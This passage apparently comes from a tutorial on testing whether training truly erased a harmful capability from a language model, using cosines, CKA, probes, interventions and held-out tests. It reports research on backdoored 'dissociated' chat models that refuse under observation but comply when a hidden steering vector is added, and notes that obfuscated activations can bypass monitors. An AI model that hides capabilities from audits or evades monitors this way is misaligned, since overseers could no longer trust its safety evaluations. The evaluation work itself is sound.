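The average cosine between unrelated texts in the original model is another baseline. Parupudi found an average of 0.47 between random pairs in Mistral-7B. If this model is similar, 0.05 is lower than the developer would get by replacing every harmful text with an unrelated one. Erasing only the harmful content would probably leave the part that all activations share, so 0.05 suggests that training did something else as well.

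The developer should also look at the individual cosines. If half of them are 0.6 and the other half are −0.5, the average is 0.05, but none of the new activations is close to perpendicular to its old value.

Centring can reverse the result. Suppose training adds the same vector m to every harmful activation, and m is perpendicular to all of them and 20 times as long. Each new activation h + m then has a cosine of 1/√401, or about 0.05, with h. But if we subtract the old average from the old activations and the new average from the new ones, m disappears and every cosine is 1. The differences between the harmful texts all remain, but the model may have trouble using them because normalisation shrinks the old content to about a twentieth of its former size before the next layer receives it.

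If the cosine stays near 0.05 after centring, a shared shift can't explain the low value. Repeating the comparison after whitening checks whether a few high-variance directions produced it, but neither step can rule out a rotation.

### A rotation that keeps the capability

A function-preserving transformation can test the developer's reasoning. As explained earlier, a rotated copy of a model can have activations perpendicular to the original's and still give the same answers. By the developer's reasoning, this copy would have lost the capability, so the reasoning is invalid even if its conclusion is true of the trained model.

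Training is unlikely to produce such a rotation, but the developer can check. They can use some of the harmful texts to find the rotation that best maps the new activations onto the old ones, then apply it to the remaining texts and recompute the cosines. If the cosines rise from 0.05 to 0.9, training mainly rotated the activations. The check needs far more than 500 texts, because with fewer texts than dimensions, a rotation can align activations that have little in common.

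Another option is a similarity measure that ignores rotations. The most popular one is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let X hold one model's activations, with a row for each text, and subtract the average from each column. Let Y hold the other model's activations on the same texts, centred in the same way. The matrix XXᵀ then contains the inner product of every pair of texts in the first model, and YYᵀ contains the same for the second. Linear CKA is

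CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / (‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖),

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is therefore itself a cosine, between two tables of inner products. It ranges from 0 to 1.

*POUR* (2025), which proposes an unlearning method, relies on CKA partly because rotations and uniform rescaling leave it unchanged. For example, if four texts have the activations (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), a quarter turn gives every activation a cosine of 0 with its old value, but the CKA between the old and new activations is 1. Stretching the second coordinate threefold lowers the CKA to 0.78.

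### How well similarity measures track behaviour

A measure that ignores rotations could still miss important changes or respond to unimportant ones. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) used BERT to test measures for both errors. They deleted the principal components of its last-layer activations, starting with the smallest, and trained probes to classify the sentiment of sentences from what remained. They counted a change as detectable once it measured larger than the difference between two BERT models trained from different random starting points.

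CKA detected the change only after 97% of the components were deleted, when probe accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). The orthogonal Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two sets of activations remain after the best rotation, detected it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%. A third measure, PWCCA, detected it at about 55%, but was too sensitive to random starting points. It gave the seventh layers of two models with different starting points a lower similarity score than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

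CKA is insensitive to small components because each one's contribution grows with the fourth power of its size. Suppose the activations have one component of size 10 and 99 components of size 1. Deleting all 99 removes half of the total variance, but the CKA between the old and new activations is still 0.995. If a capability depends on low-variance directions, training could destroy it without changing the CKA much.

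CKA can also fall sharply when little has changed. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) examined what happens when some activations move together in one direction. If one of n activations starts at a typical distance from the mean and moves far enough, the CKA approaches roughly √k/n, where k is the effective number of dimensions. With 10,000 texts and k = 16, that is 0.0004, although the other 9,999 activations have not moved. In an image classifier, they moved the activations of one class away from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. The CKA dropped to nearly zero, but a single linear classifier could still classify both the old and the new activations with over 90% accuracy.

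This matters for the developer's claim because training may shift all the harmful activations by the same vector m. On harmful texts alone, centring removes m and the CKA is 1. On an even mix of harmful and benign texts, centring subtracts only half of m from every activation, so the shift between the two groups remains. If m is long and the groups had nearly the same average before training, the CKA is close to zero. CKA can therefore indicate no change or an almost complete change from the same training, depending on the sample.

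Davari and colleagues also trained a network to keep its outputs while changing the CKA between its layers. They could make all the layers look similar or dissimilar, and test accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. They could also make the chart of CKA values between layers resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot. However, they note that many applications may never encounter such changes, and recommend using several measures, particularly when nobody knows exactly how a model was trained.

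No measure works well across all tests in newer benchmarks. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 measures on six tests, such as whether a measure can distinguish models that rely on different features. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and 11th for models of graphs. Even for language models, its performance depended on the test. In one set of BERT models, it had a correlation of 0.48 with differences in output probabilities but −0.06 with differences in accuracy. The benchmark covers only classifiers and their last hidden layers, so it is weak evidence about layer 20 of a chat model. *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, also describes such measures' performance as very task-dependent.

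CKA can still be informative about behaviour. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found consistent trends between the CKA of pairs of models and how they behaved when they interacted. But a low CKA does not establish that two models differ in what they can do, so the developer cannot use it alone to show that a function was lost. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) concludes that similar representations are sufficient for similar function but not necessary.

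### A fresh probe and the limits of activations

The developer can look for the supposedly missing information by training a new probe on the new activations. An old probe isn't enough, because rotating the activations can make it fail even if the information is still there. The probe's label would ideally be something the model has to know, such as whether a technical statement is true. A probe could learn from the words alone that a text is about chemistry, even if the model knows no chemistry.

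Suppose a probe on the original model is right 90% of the time and a fresh probe on the trained model is right 88% of the time, both on texts that neither probe saw in training. The information is still there, which is strong evidence against the developer's conclusion. If the fresh probe is right only 52% of the time, the result is less conclusive, because a nonlinear probe or a different layer might do better. Accuracy on the probe's own training texts is useless for this test, because in 4,096 dimensions a linear probe can fit any labels on 500 linearly independent activations.

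Probes, cosines and CKA share a limitation, which Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) formalise in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data). They study circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation. Their theorem covers every metric that compares circuits only by their activations. If two circuits produce the same activations on the test inputs, any such metric gives them the same score, even if only one would keep working on new kinds of input.

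For example, a test set might have certain words in every harmful request and in no benign one. Suppose one model detects the harmful intent and another detects the words, but both write the result into the same coordinate at layer 20. If their activations at that layer are identical on the whole test set, any metric based on those activations gives both models the same score. Testing them on a harmful request without those words would reveal the difference, because only the first model would detect it.

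The theorem assumes that the network has enough spare capacity to compute the same thing by another route, and that the metric uses only activations on the original kind of input. Measuring more layers or new inputs could therefore reveal the difference between the two routes. If they gave the same result on every possible input, the difference would not affect behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues define robustness by whether the circuits for each class stay similar across kinds of image and distinct from those for other classes. The theorem therefore concerns image classification, and applying it to refusals is an extrapolation.

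Their experiments are less conclusive than the theorem. Across 48 image classifiers, a score based on the structure of circuits had a rank correlation of 0.88 with accuracy on an unfamiliar style of image, compared with 0.58 for CKA. But they computed CKA from numerical summaries of the circuits rather than from activations, as is usual, so the comparison does not show how well standard CKA would have done.

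Activation monitors also become less reliable when someone optimises against them, as Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2026) found in *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*.

### The audit gap

An intervention can reveal a capability that observation misses. In the invented case, the developer could insert the original model's activations into the trained model at layer 20. If the harmful answer returns, the later layers can still produce it. The answer is certain to return if training changed only the earlier layers and the developer replaces the activations at every token, because the later layers are the same as before. In that case, training has at most blocked the capability.

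Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, built models to show how large the difference between observation and intervention can be. They took three small chat models that refuse most harmful requests and trained each one to keep refusing in ordinary use but to comply when someone adds a particular fixed vector to a middle layer. The vector is only 6% as long as a typical activation there. The training also kept ordinary outputs close to the original model's and moved some hidden activations towards those of an openly harmful model. They call the results dissociated models. The audit gap is their term for the difference between how safe a model looks under observation and how vulnerable it is to intervention.

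They used two kinds of audit that only observe a model. One tested its answers, and the other applied a probe that they had trained on the original model to separate refusals from compliant answers. They then perturbed the models' activations and weights. To compare the perturbations, they defined a Latent Vulnerability Score (LVS),

LVS = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001),

where y and y′ are the outputs before and after a perturbation δ, and S is an automatic rating of harmlessness. A high score means that a small perturbation makes the output much more harmful. In the table, each cell gives the original model first and the dissociated model second.

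| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests answered | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Gap between the probe's scores for compliant answers and refusals | 0.995 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.995 | 0.989 / 0.988 |
| Harmful requests answered under a targeted perturbation | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Median LVS | 0.22 / 0.56 | 0.23 / 0.71 | 0.08 / 0.22 |
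| Steps of harmful training until 80% compliance | 10 / 5 | 16.7 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

The search for the targeted perturbation was given the length of the fixed vector but not its direction. Random perturbations of the same length led to compliance with at most 12% of requests, so the vulnerability is specific to particular directions. The original models complied with 17 to 55% of requests when Jiang and colleagues inserted the dissociated models' activations into them, compared with 0 to 13% when they inserted the original models' own activations.

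Like the radius of a norm ball, the LVS means little unless we know how long a model's activations are. We can reasonably compare the LVS of a dissociated model with that of the model it came from if their activations have similar lengths, but we can't reasonably compare Gemma's with Qwen's.

Observation might also have worked better with different measurements. The probe used activations from the answer, but the dissociated models differed most clearly from the originals at the last token of the prompt. Finding that difference required comparison with an openly harmful version of the model, which an auditor may not have. The behavioural audit used only 15 simple jailbreak prompts. Jiang and colleagues also ran an automated search for adversarial prompts on Llama, which succeeded on 52% of requests for the dissociated model and 16% for the original, so a stronger behavioural test could have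 exposed at least that model.

These models prove that an audit gap can exist, but not that ordinary training produces one. Jiang and colleagues also audited five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including a version of Llama-3-8B trained with representation rerouting. None of the interventions noticeably affected that model, which is encouraging for the method, although the survey used only 60 prompts.

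### Behaviour on held-out cases

The developer claims that a capability is gone, so the last check has to measure what the model can do. It should use requests and attacks that the developer did not use in training or in choosing settings. Refusals are weak evidence because a model can refuse to do something it is able to do, so harmless questions that need the same knowledge are a better test.

Retraining can help distinguish a blocked capability from a missing one if the developer compares how fast the model relearns it with how fast a comparable model first learns it. Jiang and colleagues' table gives a related measure, the number of steps before a model complies, but this doesn't measure how well the model performs the task.

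The number of test cases limits how strong the conclusion can be. If none of 60 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be 5%, since a rate of 5% would produce no successes in about 5% of such tests (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). An attacker who made 20 independent attempts at that rate would have a 64% chance of at least one success. With no successes in 500 attempts, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 0.6%. Neither limit applies to kinds of attack that the developer did not try.

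### Matching the evidence to the claim

If every check supports the developer's claim that the capability is gone, the cosine of 0.05 adds little, because the evidence comes mainly from the probes, interventions and behavioural tests. The cosine would be enough for a more modest claim, such as that training changed harmful activations more than benign ones. The table gives the weakest evidence that would reasonably support each type of claim.

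| Claim | Weakest evidence that suffices | Commonest misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Training changed activations on harmful text in particular | Old-to-new cosines on harmful and benign text, before and after centring | A low cosine means that information is gone |
| Two activations have related content | A cosine clearly above that of unrelated pairs, after centring | A cosine of 0.8 is high in any model |
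| Two models represent a set of texts similarly | Agreement between several measures that ignore rotations | A high CKA means that the models behave alike |
| An activation contains some information | A fresh probe that beats chance on new texts | The model uses that information |
| An activation has lost some information | Several kinds of fresh probe fail where they succeeded on the original model | The old probe's failure is enough |
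| A direction influences a behaviour | A larger effect than random directions of equal length have | No other direction influences it |
| A model withstands small internal changes | A targeted search fails, although it succeeds on a model known to be vulnerable | Surviving random perturbations is enough |
| A capability is gone | Failure on new tests that give no reason to refuse, and relearning no faster than in a model that never had it | A model that refuses is unable to comply |
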